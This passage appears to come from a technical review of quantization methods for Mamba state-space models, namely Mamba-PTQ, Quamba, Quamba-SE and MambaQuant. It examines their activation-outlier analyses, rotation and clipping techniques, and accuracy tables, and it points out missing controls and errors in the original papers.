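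A method such as SmoothQuant chooses its scaling factors separately for each layer, so it only needs the same channels to be large across tokens and texts within that layer. The inner outliers could meet this requirement even though their positions vary irregularly across layers. Pierro and Abreu do not report whether they do. Zhang and colleagues measured persistence across tokens in Qwen3-8B and found it weakest at the down-projection, inside the feed-forward layer. Both studies found less regularity inside the blocks than at their inputs, although Pierro and Abreu compared layers rather than tokens.

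Normalization might also account for some of the recurring channels' size, since RMSNorm multiplies each channel of the residual vector by a learned gain before the input projection receives it. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) examined the two steps of normalization separately in transformers. They found that multiplying by the gains added many outlier channels, while standardizing each token's vector added none. The Mamba-PTQ plots don't show whether the same channels would stand out before the gains are applied. Later studies of optimizers address the separate question of why training makes particular residual channels large.

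Pierro and Abreu conclude that Mamba has the same pattern of outlier channels as transformers. This is a fair description of the residual channels, where the outliers are few and recur from layer to layer. The comparison has less support for the inner channels, because the transformer tensor most like Mamba's gated output is the input to the down-projection, which Dettmers and colleagues left out of their analysis.

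### Setting the outliers to zero

To find out whether the outliers matter, Pierro and Abreu set them to zero and tested the models on six tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The paper does not include the row for random guessing, which is calculated from the number of answer choices.

| Outliers removed | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | RTE | COPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
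| *Random guessing* | about 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| **Mamba-130m:** none | 44.25 | 35.25 | 64.47 | 52.00 | 54.87 | 65 | 52.64 |
| in | 0 | 25.61 | 53.75 | 51.14 | 52.71 | 53 | 39.37 |
| x | 26.88 | 26.73 | 58.49 | 49.57 | 55.60 | 63 | 46.71 |
| dt | 44.25 | 30.80 | 64.47 | 52.09 | 54.87 | 65 | 51.91 |
| out | 32.45 | 30.42 | 65.34 | 53.35 | 53.43 | 70 | 50.83 |
| All four | 0 | 25.83 | 54.52 | 53.12 | 52.71 | 54 | 40.03 |
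| **Mamba-2.8b:** none | 69.24 | 66.16 | 75.24 | 63.46 | 52.71 | 84 | 68.46 |
| All four | 7.45 | 49.43 | 66.92 | 58.25 | 53.79 | 70 | 50.97 |

The paper gives the average drops as 12.61% and 17.49%, which are percentage points. The smaller model's average had been only about 15 points above guessing, and it lost more than four fifths of that margin. The larger model lost somewhat more than half of its margin. The effect is clearest on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage and guessing scores close to zero.

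The HellaSwag scores look inconsistent. Removing the dt outliers left four of the other five scores unchanged and moved the fifth by 0.09 points, yet the HellaSwag score fell by 4.45. The baseline was probably scored by a different rule from the other rows. The main result holds without HellaSwag, as the average score still drops by 13.2 points for Mamba-130m and 17.6 for Mamba-2.8b.

Removing outliers from the input projection caused almost all the damage in Mamba-130m. On its own, it reduced LAMBADA accuracy to zero and the average to 39.37%, slightly below the average when outliers were removed from all four layers. These outliers recur across blocks, so the experiment removed largely the same few residual channels from the input of every block. At the x and out layers, it removed a different set in each block, and the average fell by 5.9 points for x and 1.8 for out. The most damaging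 outliers were therefore in the residual stream between blocks, where a rotation can be merged into the weights.

### The missing controls

Pierro and Abreu based this test on one by Dettmers and colleagues, who also removed an equal number of random channels as a control. In the transformers, removing the outliers cut the average weight that attention gave to its top-ranked token from about 40% to about 20%, while removing random channels cut it by at most 0.3%. Mamba-PTQ has no such control, so it does not show how much accuracy Mamba would lose if seven other channels were removed. Judging by the transformer results, the loss would probably be small, but Mamba is a different architecture.

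A comparison with random channels sometimes reverses a conclusion. Raman and colleagues replaced outlier channels in the weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B with their mean, then did the same to random channels. With a threshold of two standard deviations, replacing outliers among the normalization gains raised perplexity from 7.83 to 61.95, while replacing random channels raised it to 8.04. In the query, key and value matrices, replacing outliers raised perplexity to 10.97, less than the 14.04 from replacing random channels.

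Even a random control would not account for the effect of size. Setting channel j of the input u to zero changes the output of the matrix by u_j times row j of the weights. If the rows are similar in size, removing a channel with a value 50 times larger than the others changes the output about 50 times as much, whatever the channel represents. A stricter control would disturb other channels by the same total amount.

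Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied a size-matched control to whole blocks of an image model that combines Mamba and attention. They replaced a block's output with its average, then compared the damage with that from an equally large change with shuffled channels. For single blocks of the smallest model, the damage was almost the same. When they disabled all six Mamba blocks at once, accuracy fell by 3.90 points, compared with 1.80 for the more damaging of two shuffled versions. The size of the change can therefore account for nearly all of the damage from replacing a single block, but less than half of the damage from disabling all six Mamba blocks in the same model.

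Kousar and Zia warn that shuffling can be too harsh in networks with outlier channels, because it moves large values into channels that are normally small. So they also tried flipping the sign of the change in randomly chosen channels. If the change sets an outlier to zero, flipping the sign of that change would double the outlier instead. This would be a simple test to run on Mamba.

A channel could also be essential without carrying any information about the text. If its value is nearly the same at every token, it acts as a constant offset that later weights were trained to work with. Setting the channel to zero removes this offset, whereas setting it to its average would keep it. Dettmers and colleagues found that almost all transformer outliers were either always positive or always negative, which fits this possibility. The Mamba-PTQ plots show absolute values, so they omit the sign.

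In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) later compared removing selected channels with removing random ones, though they did not select by size. They ranked the channels of each block's output by their value multiplied by the gradient of the correct prediction, then zeroed the top 1%, 5% or 10% in Mamba-130m and two other recurrent models. Zeroing the top 5 to 10% weakened the models' ability to repeat earlier sequences more than zeroing as many random channels did. Some channels therefore matter more than others for this task, but Bajaj and colleagues did not check whether these were the outlier channels.

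The zeroing experiment shows that a trained Mamba model fails when its outlier channels are deleted, so quantization methods cannot discard them. Without these controls, however, the experiment does not establish that the channels matter more than their size alone would predict.

### Eight-bit quantization without any remedy

Pierro and Abreu also quantized the models with a single step size per tensor and no treatment of outliers. In Mamba-1.4b, W8A8 quantization reduced accuracy from 64.95% to 55.35% on LAMBADA, from 74.16% to 70.24% on PIQA and from 61.4% to 54.3% on WinoGrande. With 8-bit weights alone, LAMBADA accuracy was 63.01%, so most of the loss in this model came from quantizing the activations. With 4-bit weights, LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero.

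From these results they conclude that activation outliers cause the difficulty of quantizing Mamba. Their own figures for the smaller models point elsewhere, as the LAMBADA scores (in percent) for the most complete quantization show:

| Model | Original | 8-bit weights only | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130m | 44.25 | 5.53 | 4.31 |
| Mamba-370m | 55.62 | 16.61 | 10.29 |
| Mamba-790m | 61.71 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
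| Mamba-1.4b | 64.95 | 63.01 | 55.35 |
| Mamba-2.8b | 69.24 | not reported | 51.39 |

In the three smallest models, quantizing the weights alone destroyed most of the accuracy. This may be partly because each weight tensor had a single step size instead of a separate one for each output channel.

The evidence is indirect even for Mamba-1.4b. According to the paper's description, Pierro and Abreu rounded activations at the outputs of the linear layers, but they appear to have found the outliers at the inputs. A direct test would keep the outlier channels in 16 bits, as LLM.int8() does, and check whether accuracy recovers. Pierro and Abreu suggest SmoothQuant as a next step but report no results with it. They also left the scan output in floating point, and Quamba found the most troublesome values there three months later.

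## Quamba: large values at the output of the scan, October 2024

In October 2024, Chiang and colleagues posted *Quamba*, which quantizes the input and output activations of the selective scan to 8 bits. They found that the input x has only small values, but rounding it greatly reduces accuracy. The output is a problem because it has values of 100 or more.

### Small inputs, large outputs

Chiang and colleagues ran samples of the Pile, a large text collection, through four Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and plotted the distribution of values in every layer. Values at the scan input typically stayed below 10, but the largest values at the output reached 100 or more and grew towards the last layers. If the whole tensor shares a single 8-bit step size and its maximum is 100, every output smaller than about 0.39 in magnitude rounds to zero.

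A maximum of 10 makes the rounding step for x ten times smaller than a maximum of 100 would, but rounding x still led to the largest errors in the scan's output. Chiang and colleagues therefore tried several ways of storing x in 8 bits, using Quamba's settings for all other tensors. The table gives accuracy on LAMBADA in percent.

| Treatment of x | 130M | 370M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
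| 16 bits | 41.24 | 51.81 | 63.82 | 67.51 |
| Step from the maximum of the calibration text | 34.10 | 45.78 | 44.89 | 55.71 |
| Step from the maximum of the current input | 40.38 | 51.45 | 62.55 | 66.62 |
| Step from the 99.999th percentile | 40.61 | 50.37 | 60.43 | 65.67 |
| Percentile, asymmetric range | 40.73 | 50.46 | 63.09 | 66.76 |
| Nearest power of two | 40.31 | 51.80 | 63.57 | 67.51 |

The unquantized 2.8B model scores 69.1%, so the first row most likely keeps only x in 16 bits. Compared with that row, a step based on the calibration maximum lowers the score by 12 points in the 2.8B model and 19 in the 1.4B model.

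Using the maximum of the current input recovers nearly all of this loss, so most inputs must have a maximum well below the one in the calibration text. The most extreme values of x are rare, unlike those of an outlier channel, which are large across tokens and inputs.

Rounding to the nearest power of two also works, even though it can change a value by about a third. It does not reduce the 2.8B model's performance. This suggests that the model can tolerate large proportional errors in x as long as small values are not rounded to zero. An evenly spaced grid stores the large values accurately but rounds many small ones to zero.

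The asymmetric range helps because x is the output of a SiLU function, which never falls below about −0.28. A symmetric grid from −10 to 10 reserves 127 integers for negative values, and x uses only four of them. A grid from −0.28 to 10 would have a step about half as large. Chiang and colleagues still chose the symmetric version because common software libraries support it.

### Whether the rotation comes before or after the gate

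Quamba applies a Hadamard rotation to the large outputs. Its equations omit the gate and rotate the scan output y, but the block's algebra requires the rotation to come after the gate.

*Quamba2* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead authors, describes Quamba's Hadamard matrices as transforming the input of the output projection. That input is the gated output g, so Quamba almost certainly rotates g and not y.

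The plots are harder to interpret because their labels refer to the output of the scan, and a discussion that omits the gate could use that label for the vector before or after gating. The gate multiplies each channel by SiLU(z), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is strongly negative. A scan output of 20 with z = 5 gives a gated output of about 99, while a scan output of 100 with z = −10 gives a value close to zero. The plots therefore do not establish that the scan alone produces values of 100.

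### Clipping the input and rotating the output

To prepare a model, Chiang and colleagues run 512 random sentences from the Pile through it and record the range of each tensor. For most tensors, they divide the largest absolute value by 127 to get a fixed quantization step. For x, they use the 99.999th percentile instead of the largest value, and clip anything above it. The 2.8B model has 5,120 inner channels, so this clips about one value per layer in every 20 tokens.

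Quamba rotates the output g with a Hadamard matrix H, whose entries are +1 and −1, and folds the inverse rotation into the output projection. It computes HᵀW_out in advance and stores it in 8 bits. During inference, it computes gH with the fast Hadamard transform and rounds the result in the same operation, using a step size measured on rotated calibration data. Because H is not normalised, the product (gH)(HᵀW_out) is n times too large for n channels, but the quantization steps can absorb the correction.

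In normalised form, the rotation would turn a lone value of 100 among 5,120 channels into values of about 1.4. It can lower the maximum this much only if a few channels dominate the token's vector. If all channels were similarly large, the typical value would be just as large after the rotation, because the rotation preserves the vector's length. The success of the rotation is therefore evidence that the large values are concentrated in a few channels at any one token, but not that the same channels are large at every token. Xu and colleagues later found that the variance of the rotated channels is still somewhat uneven.

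The convolution, the projections and the scan take 8-bit inputs and weights. The scan's immediate output, the normalization and the residual stream stay in 16 bits. Quantization reduces the 2.8B model from 5.29 to 2.76 GB.

### How much each step contributes

Chiang and colleagues tested the two steps separately. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tasks, where random guessing would score about 29%.

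| Treatment | 130M | 370M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | 44.7 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Plain W8A8 | 37.4 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| W8A8, clipping x only | 38.7 | 41.9 | 47.4 | 48.5 |
| W8A8, rotating the output only | 41.8 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| W8A8, both | 43.5 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

In the 2.8B model, plain quantization loses about half of the accuracy above chance. Clipping x alone recovers 2.6 points and rotating the outputs alone recovers 10.5, but doing both recovers 16.3, more than the sum of the two. The large outputs do more damage than the large values in x, and clipping x helps much more once the outputs are rotated. In the two smallest models, the combined gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains.

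Part of the loss comes from using fixed quantization steps. The 2.8B model averaged 59.4% when the program measured every range during inference, without clipping or rotation. Calibration maxima that ordinary inputs rarely reach may therefore cause much of the loss from plain quantization, in addition to the unevenness between channels.

The best clipping threshold for x depends on the size of the model, as the LAMBADA scores in percent show:

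| Model | 99th percentile | 99.9th | 99.99th | 99.999th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 10.8 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| 370M | 20.4 | 44.7 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 1.4B | 44.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 60.4 |
| 2.8B | 58.9 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 65.5 |

Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models have more outliers. Larger models also tolerate clipping better. Clipping the largest 1% of scan inputs lowers the 130M model's score from 44.2% to 10.8%, but the 2.8B model's only from 69.1% to 58.9%. The largest values of x therefore carry information, especially in small models, and a method can safely clip only a tiny fraction of x. An algorithm that optimises the clipping thresholds raised the 2.8B model's LAMBADA score to 66.9% and its six-task average to 62.5%.

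Quamba's methods are not enough at 4 bits. With W4A4, its average accuracy on the 2.8B model fell to 29.3%, which is about chance. The weights may be part of the cause, because Quamba uses one step size per weight tensor, and Pierro and Abreu had found that quantizing only the weights to 4 bits in this way reduced LAMBADA accuracy to zero.

Chiang and colleagues also tested Quamba on the hybrid model Jamba. Jamba's accuracy on LAMBADA was 74.0% in 16 bits, and 73.9% when LLM.int8() quantized everything except the Mamba layers. When LLM.int8() also quantized the Mamba layers, the model had no meaningful accuracy. When Quamba quantized those layers instead, accuracy was 72.9%.

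LLM.int8() multiplies outlier channels in 16 bits and does not quantize the scan, so its failure is surprising. It should have worked if outliers at the inputs to linear layers were the only problem. Chiang and colleagues do not explain the failure, and a software incompatibility could also have caused it.

### Why a direct port of QuaRot is slower

Chiang and colleagues also adapted two transformer methods, SmoothQuant and QuaRot, to Mamba. Pierro and Abreu had suggested SmoothQuant as a next step. The table compares them on the 2.8B model. The A5000 is a workstation graphics card, and the Orin Nano is a small board for edge devices. Times are in milliseconds, for generating one token and for reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

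| Method | Accuracy (%) | A5000, token | A5000, prompt | Orin Nano, token | Orin Nano, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 63.1 | 9.86 | 102 | 103.56 | 1,634 |
| SmoothQuant | 57.3 | 6.81 | 79 | 56.53 | 1,124 |
| QuaRot port | 62.4 | 10.46 | 104 | 67.76 | 1,454 |
| Quamba | 62.2 | 8.12 | 85 | 60.17 | 1,181 |

SmoothQuant is the fastest but loses nearly 6 points. Chiang and colleagues attribute its remaining loss to rounding x. The QuaRot port is as accurate as Quamba, and their WikiText-2 perplexities are 9.89 and 9.91. On the A5000, however, the port is slower than the original model at both generating tokens and reading this prompt.

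The port is slow because it rotates x as well as the output. A rotation of x can't be merged into the operations before x or the scan after it, so during inference the program has to rotate x, round it, and rotate it back before the scan.

The port also has to rearrange the whole tensor in memory before the first rotation and again after the second. This is because the convolution stores all the tokens of one channel next to each other, while the Hadamard transformation needs all the channels of one token next to each other. Quamba rounds x inside the convolution step and passes it straight to the scan. It takes 22% less time per token than the port on the A5000 and 11% less on the Orin Nano.

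### Do rounding errors accumulate in the scan?

Chiang and colleagues suggest that x is sensitive because the scan's parameters B, C and Δ all depend on it. They also prove a bound on how far rounding errors can build up in the recurrent state. If r_t is the rounding error in the input at token t, the error e_t in the state follows the same recurrence as the state itself:

e_t = A_t e_{t−1} + B r_t

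Quamba assumes that the rounding error is at most ε, the norm of B is at most b, and the decay satisfies ‖A_t‖ ≤ a·e^(t−T), where a < 1, e is Euler's number and T is the length of the text. The error at token t is then at most εb / (1 − a·e^(t−T)), which becomes εb / (1 − a) at the last token.

The proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the assumption about the decay is unrealistic. Ten tokens before the end of the text, the decay factor could be at most 0.00005, so the model would erase almost its entire state at every early token. At initialization, the slowest state entries in Mamba have decay factors of 0.9 to 0.999. The assumed limit also depends on the text length T, so the same token would need a different decay if more text followed it, but Mamba's decay at a token cannot depend on later tokens.

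Chiang and colleagues assumed that each decay factor shrinks exponentially towards the start of the text. The assumption seems to come from a plot of Mamba-130m, in which the product of the decays over several tokens shrinks as the span gets longer. But a product shrinks exponentially even when every factor is the same number below 1, so this doesn't imply that the individual factors shrink.

A constant limit is enough for the result. If ‖A_t‖ ≤ a < 1 at every token, applying the recurrence repeatedly from e_0 = 0 gives

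‖e_t‖ ≤ εb (1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)) < εb / (1 − a)

This is the bound they give for the last token, and it now holds at every token.

The bound still does not explain the sensitivity of x. Mamba multiplies each input by the same step size Δ that sets the decay, which offsets the factor 1/(1 − a). For a state entry with A = −1 and Δ = 0.001, the decay a is 0.999 and the factor is 1,000, but the input weight is 0.001 times B, so the error stays below about ε|B|. The recurrence also accumulates x the same way it accumulates the errors in x.

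The bound treats the scan's parameters B, C and Δ as exact, but Quamba also computes them from the rounded x, so the bound leaves out the effect that Chiang and colleagues suspect. One could test their explanation by computing these parameters from the exact x while giving the scan the rounded x, and then swapping the two. Given the results with powers of two, small values of x are particularly worth checking, since many of them together could affect B, C and Δ.

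### Are attention outputs smooth?

Chiang and colleagues argue that these problems are specific to state-space models. They compared Mamba 2.8B with two transformers of similar size, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B, by quantizing different tensors and measuring LAMBADA accuracy. In Mamba, quantizing x and y caused the largest losses. In the transformers, quantizing the attention layer's input, its queries, keys and values, or its output made little difference, while quantizing the input to the feed-forward layer's down-projection reduced accuracy most. Plots of the last layer of Mamba and Llama also showed outliers in Mamba's scan output but not in Llama's attention output.

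The structure of attention may explain this. Each channel of an attention output, before the output projection, is a weighted average of that channel's values at the current and earlier tokens, so it can't exceed the largest of those values. The scan output is a sum of products between C and the state, and has no such limit.

However, a Mamba block serves as both attention and a feed-forward layer. Its gated output and the input to Llama's down-projection are both channelwise products that are then projected back to the residual stream. If those are the right two tensors to compare, the architectures look more alike. Pythia's feed-forward layer has no gate, so gating may not fully explain the large values there.

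The plots also cover only one text sample and one layer of each model. Mamba's outliers are largest near the end of the network, so the last layer shows the strongest contrast.

Some later figures appear to contradict Chiang and colleagues' claim about attention. In *RAMP*, Gautam and Jha (2026) report a maximum of 127.3 for the attention output projections of Llama-2-7B and 156.8 for the down-projections, each about 100 times the median. They do not specify whether they measured the input or the output of these projections, and only the input would be relevant to the claim. The medians are also puzzling, because they report a maximum of 4.2 and a median of 3.8 for the embeddings, which would be very odd for individual activations but plausible for a set of maxima.

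*Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of activation outliers at the attention output projection of Llama-2-7B varies greatly between layers, so findings from a last layer may not hold for others. But the measurement used a single input token, "is", so attention had no other tokens to average over.

A broader survey gives the claim limited support. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest activation in each of 24 transformer checkpoints. It was in the residual stream in 22 of them and never in an attention output. These maximums ranged from over a hundred to nearly 700,000, so attention outputs could still contain values of 100 or more. They also did not measure the input to the down-projection.

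The claim that attention inputs are smooth is weaker. Yao and colleagues examined layer inputs in four transformers, including Llama 3.2 3B, the model in Chiang and colleagues' plots. In most layers, the largest values were several orders of magnitude above the median. Yao and colleagues may have measured the residual stream before normalization, which would make the comparison indirect. But *OSC*, a separate study by Zhang and colleagues, found persistent outlier channels in the attention inputs of Qwen3-8B, which is also evidence against the claim.

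The best support for a difference at the output comes from a related architecture. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models in a 4-bit format and looked for the operations most sensitive to quantization. These were the value projection in Qwen3-1.7B, which uses ordinary attention, and the output projection in a model with gated linear attention, which carries a decaying state as Mamba does. They link the output projection's sensitivity to the gates just before it, where magnitudes reached about 350. The output projection is therefore a weak point for quantization in both Mamba and this model. But the gated model had fewer extreme values overall than Qwen, so the results do not support a general claim that recurrent models have worse outliers.

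### Keeping the outliers at coarse precision: Quamba-SE

Clipping x discards the size of its largest values. Chen and Hemani (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, propose a variant called Quamba-SE, for "soft edge", which stores these values with a larger quantization step. It uses Quamba's step for ordinary values, a quarter of that step for small values, and four times the step for values above a threshold. Small and large values each get integers from −64 to 63. For large values, the integer is the number of these larger steps from the threshold, so the largest representable value is 63 × 4 = 252 ordinary steps above it, compared with 127 steps for Quamba's whole positive range. Quamba-SE still clips anything beyond its own limit.

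Chen and Hemani designed this as a hardware circuit but tested it only in simulation, on Mamba-130M. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tasks. The unquantized model scored 44.74%.

| Source of the quantization steps | Quamba | Quamba-SE |
|---|---|---|
| New calibration, 99.99th percentile | 43.86 | 44.08 |
| New calibration, 99.999th percentile | 42.99 | 43.58 |
| Published Quamba model | 42.82 | 43.65 |

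The average improved by less than a point in all three cases. Changing the percentile from 99.999 to 99.99 in ordinary Quamba gained 0.87 points, more than Quamba-SE added in any row. With the 99.99th percentile, accuracy fell on three of the six tasks. Some gains also put the quantized model above the original, for example 53.41% against 52.00% on WinoGrande, so part of the improvement is probably noise.

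The comparison may also favour Quamba-SE by allowing it more storage. Its ordinary range has 256 codes and its two special ranges have 128 each, for a total of 512, which requires nine bits per value. Chen and Hemani use one of the eight bits to distinguish small values from large ones, but the circuit also needs a flag to separate both from ordinary values.

Quamba-SE changes both the precision of small values and the treatment of outliers, and Chen and Hemani do not test the two changes separately. Chiang and colleagues' experiments with x suggest that the finer step for small values could account for much of the gain.

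## MambaQuant: why a Hadamard rotation was not enough, January 2025

Quamba used a Hadamard rotation to spread out the large values at the output projection. Three months later, Xu and colleagues found that rotation was not enough for some models. They applied QuaRot, a rotation method for transformers, to Vision Mamba (Vim), an image classifier that reads patches of a picture as tokens. At W8A8, the accuracy of Vim-T, a small fine-tuned model, fell from 78.3% to 57.4% on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

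The rotation still helped, since plain rounding gave only 32.4%. The accuracy lost with QuaRot varied greatly between models. It was 16.8 points in the original Vim-T, 6 to 7 in the larger Vim models, and at most 1.6 in Mamba-ND, another family of image and video models. In Mamba language models it was 1.7 to 3.2 points.

Xu and colleagues used static quantization steps for the vision models and dynamic steps for the language models, which may explain part of the gap between images and language. Static steps make quantization harder. In Chiang and colleagues' tests of Mamba 2.8B, dynamic steps had recovered much of the loss from plain W8A8 quantization.

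### Why correlated channels stay uneven

Xu and colleagues argue that a Hadamard rotation brings the channels' largest values closer together but leaves their variances uneven. A channel with a large variance then sets the quantization step for the others.

Let C be the covariance matrix of m channels. Its diagonal entry C_jj is the variance of channel j, and C_jk is positive if channels j and k tend to rise together. If s_jl = ±1 is the sign of the Hadamard matrix's entry in row j and column l, the variance of channel l after the rotation is

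Var_l = (1/m) (Σ_j C_jj + 2 Σ_{j<k} s_jl s_kl C_jk)

The first sum is the same for every channel. The second changes with l, because each column of the matrix has different signs. If the channels are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and the rotation equalises the variances exactly, however uneven they were before. The rotation can therefore handle a lone outlier channel that varies independently of the others. Any unevenness left after the rotation comes from correlations between channels.

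No fixed rotation can even out the variance across channels for all data. For any orthogonal matrix Q, if the activations vary only along its first column, rotating them by Q puts all the variance in the first channel.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with four tokens and four channels. The last three rows of the table are calculated from their numbers.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
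|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Token 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 1 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Token 4 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Variance | 6 | 6.67 | 8.67 | 20.67 |
| Variance after the Hadamard rotation | 1.83 | 30.5 | 7.5 | 2.17 |
| Variance along the principal components | 33.2 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Principal components, then Hadamard | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Sign of channel 4 flipped, then Hadamard | 11.17 | 6.5 | 12.17 | 12.17 |

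The paper lists the third channel's variance after the Hadamard rotation as 8.75. The correct value must be 7.5, because a rotation preserves the total variance, which is 42 here.

The variances are more uneven after the rotation than before it. If the channels were uncorrelated, the rotation would give each one the average variance, 10.5. But the signs in the second column of the Hadamard matrix, (1, −1, 1, −1), happen to make all six covariance terms positive. These terms add up to 40, and the formula adds half of that to the average, so the second rotated channel has a variance of 30.5.

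The quantization step depends on the largest absolute value, so uneven variances do not always make it larger. In this example, the variances become more uneven, but the largest absolute value falls from 6 to 5.5.

The example also depends heavily on the signs. Flipping the sign of channel 4 before applying the same Hadamard matrix reduces the largest variance from 30.5 to 12.17. Many implementations flip the signs of random channels for this reason. Averaged over random signs, the covariance terms cancel, so each channel's expected variance is the average variance. The typical deviation from that average is at most √2 times the average, even if the data vary along a single direction. Xu and colleagues describe their Hadamard matrix as fixed and report no test with random signs, so their results do not show how much of the problem this simpler change would solve.

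### Rotating to the principal components first

Their first remedy removes the correlations before the Hadamard rotation. The principal components of a dataset are perpendicular directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. Rotating to them is called the Karhunen-Loève transformation, or KLT. If the columns of K are these directions, the covariance matrix of XK is diagonal, with the variances λ_1, …, λ_m on its diagonal. Multiplying by the Hadamard matrix H then gives every channel the same variance:

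Var_l = (1/m) Σ_j λ_j

In the example, the KLT on its own makes the variances even less equal, ranging from 33.2 to zero. The Hadamard matrix then makes them exactly equal, because the KLT has removed the covariances that would have kept them uneven. The largest absolute value falls to about 4.5.

The product KH is orthogonal, so it can replace an ordinary Hadamard matrix wherever the weights absorb the rotation. Xu and colleagues use it for the residual stream and for the low-rank vector δ, from which Mamba computes its step sizes. They calculate K in advance from sample data.

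The variances are exactly equal only for the data used to compute K. If every block shares one rotation of the residual stream, as in QuaRot, that rotation cannot fit the covariance of every block's input. The rotation also acts on the rows of the input projection, whose weights have their own covariance. Xu and colleagues plot improvements for both weights and activations but do not explain how they chose K when the two conflict.

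MambaQuant tested whether K carries over to new inputs. It calculated K from 384 ImageNet images for the first block of Vim-T, then plotted the activations for other images. The channels stayed fairly even for images similar to those 384, and the result for very different images was no worse than with a Hadamard matrix alone. For language models, it calculated K from text in HellaSwag, which is also one of the five test tasks. This does not seem to have given HellaSwag an advantage, since its score on Mamba 2.8B fell by 0.1 points at W8A8 while three of the other four scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

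Equalizing the variances also leaves the channel means unchanged. Xu and colleagues write that the means in Mamba are typically close to zero, but they give no figures for the outlier channels. Those figures could matter because Dettmers and colleagues found that nearly all transformer outliers keep the same sign. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* describes BASE-Q, a transformer method that also combines principal components with a Hadamard matrix. Its developers found that differences between channel means caused up to 85% of a layer's rounding error after rotation in Qwen2.5-3B.

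The KLT is too slow for rotations during inference. K has no regular pattern that a fast algorithm could exploit, so rotating 5,120 channels would take about 26 million multiplications per token, while the fast Hadamard transform needs about 63,000 additions and subtractions.

### Rescaling the channels before an online rotation

Two rotations have to run during inference, one on the gated output g and the other on the 16 state entries of each inner channel as they leave the scan. Before each rotation, Xu and colleagues divide each channel by a factor s, as SmoothQuant does, and multiply the matching weights by s.

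Rescaling before the rotation reduces the variances of the largest channels, and therefore their covariances. If two strongly correlated channels dominate a vector, a plain Hadamard rotation gives half of the new channels a large variance and the other half a small one. If rescaling first makes those two channels no larger than each of thousands of independent ones, their correlation hardly affects the variances after rotation.

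The rescaling also moves some of the range from the activations into the weights, which would reduce the activation error even if the variances stayed uneven. So an improvement from this step is not clear evidence that uneven variance was the problem.

In a transformer, the layer before can usually absorb the division by s. Here the gated output is y ⊙ SiLU(z), and SiLU does not commute with a change of scale. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the gate's weights by s and change the activation function to

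S-SiLU(a, s) = a · σ(s · a), with σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

The gate now receives z/s, and the function returns (z/s) σ(z), which is exactly SiLU(z)/s. For z = 2 and s = 4, the original gate returns 1.76. The changed function receives 0.5 and returns 0.44, a quarter of 1.76. An ordinary SiLU would return 0.31 for the same input. The correction adds one multiplication per channel and requires storing 5,120 factors per block in Mamba 2.8B.

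The recurrent state needs a different treatment. To divide state entry n by s_n and multiply the same entry of C by s_n, the program must change everything that feeds the state:

h_1 / s = (exp(Δ_1 A) / s) h_0 + (Δ_1 B_1 / s) x_1

The weights that produce B can absorb the division in the second term. For the first term, Xu and colleagues subtract ln s from Δ_1 A, because exp(Δ_1 A − ln s) = exp(Δ_1 A) / s. They do this only for the first token, because the state is in the new scale from then on and dividing again at every token would shrink it repeatedly.

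The state h_0 is normally zero at the start of a text, so the shift in the first decay has no effect and rescaling B and C is enough. The shift matters only if the scan starts from a state saved from an unscaled model.

According to Xu and colleagues, the two online rotations add 0.91% to the number of operations in Mamba 2.8B for a text of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, about five sixths of the added operations come from rotating the state, because every inner channel needs its own 16-point transform. They give no running times. Those also depend on moving data in memory, as in Chiang and colleagues' QuaRot port.

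### Results at 8 and 4 bits

The table gives accuracy in percent, on ImageNet for the two Vim models and averaged over five tasks for the language models.

| Method | Vim-T, fine-tuned | Vim-B | Mamba-790m | Mamba-2.8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 78.3 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
| **W8A8:** plain rounding | 32.4 | 52.2 | 44.9 | 58.4 |
| SmoothQuant | 32.3 | 52.1 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| QuaRot | 57.4 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 59.3 |
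| MambaQuant | 77.8 | 80.1 | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| **W4A8:** plain rounding | 25.0 | 46.2 | 35.4 | 54.8 |
| SmoothQuant | 26.0 | 46.7 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| QuaRot | 48.5 | 72.8 | 40.0 | 58.5 |
| MambaQuant | 73.7 | 79.8 | 45.8 | 58.5 |

At 8 bits, MambaQuant stays within one point of the original in every model. SmoothQuant does little better than plain rounding, and it does worse in Mamba-790m.

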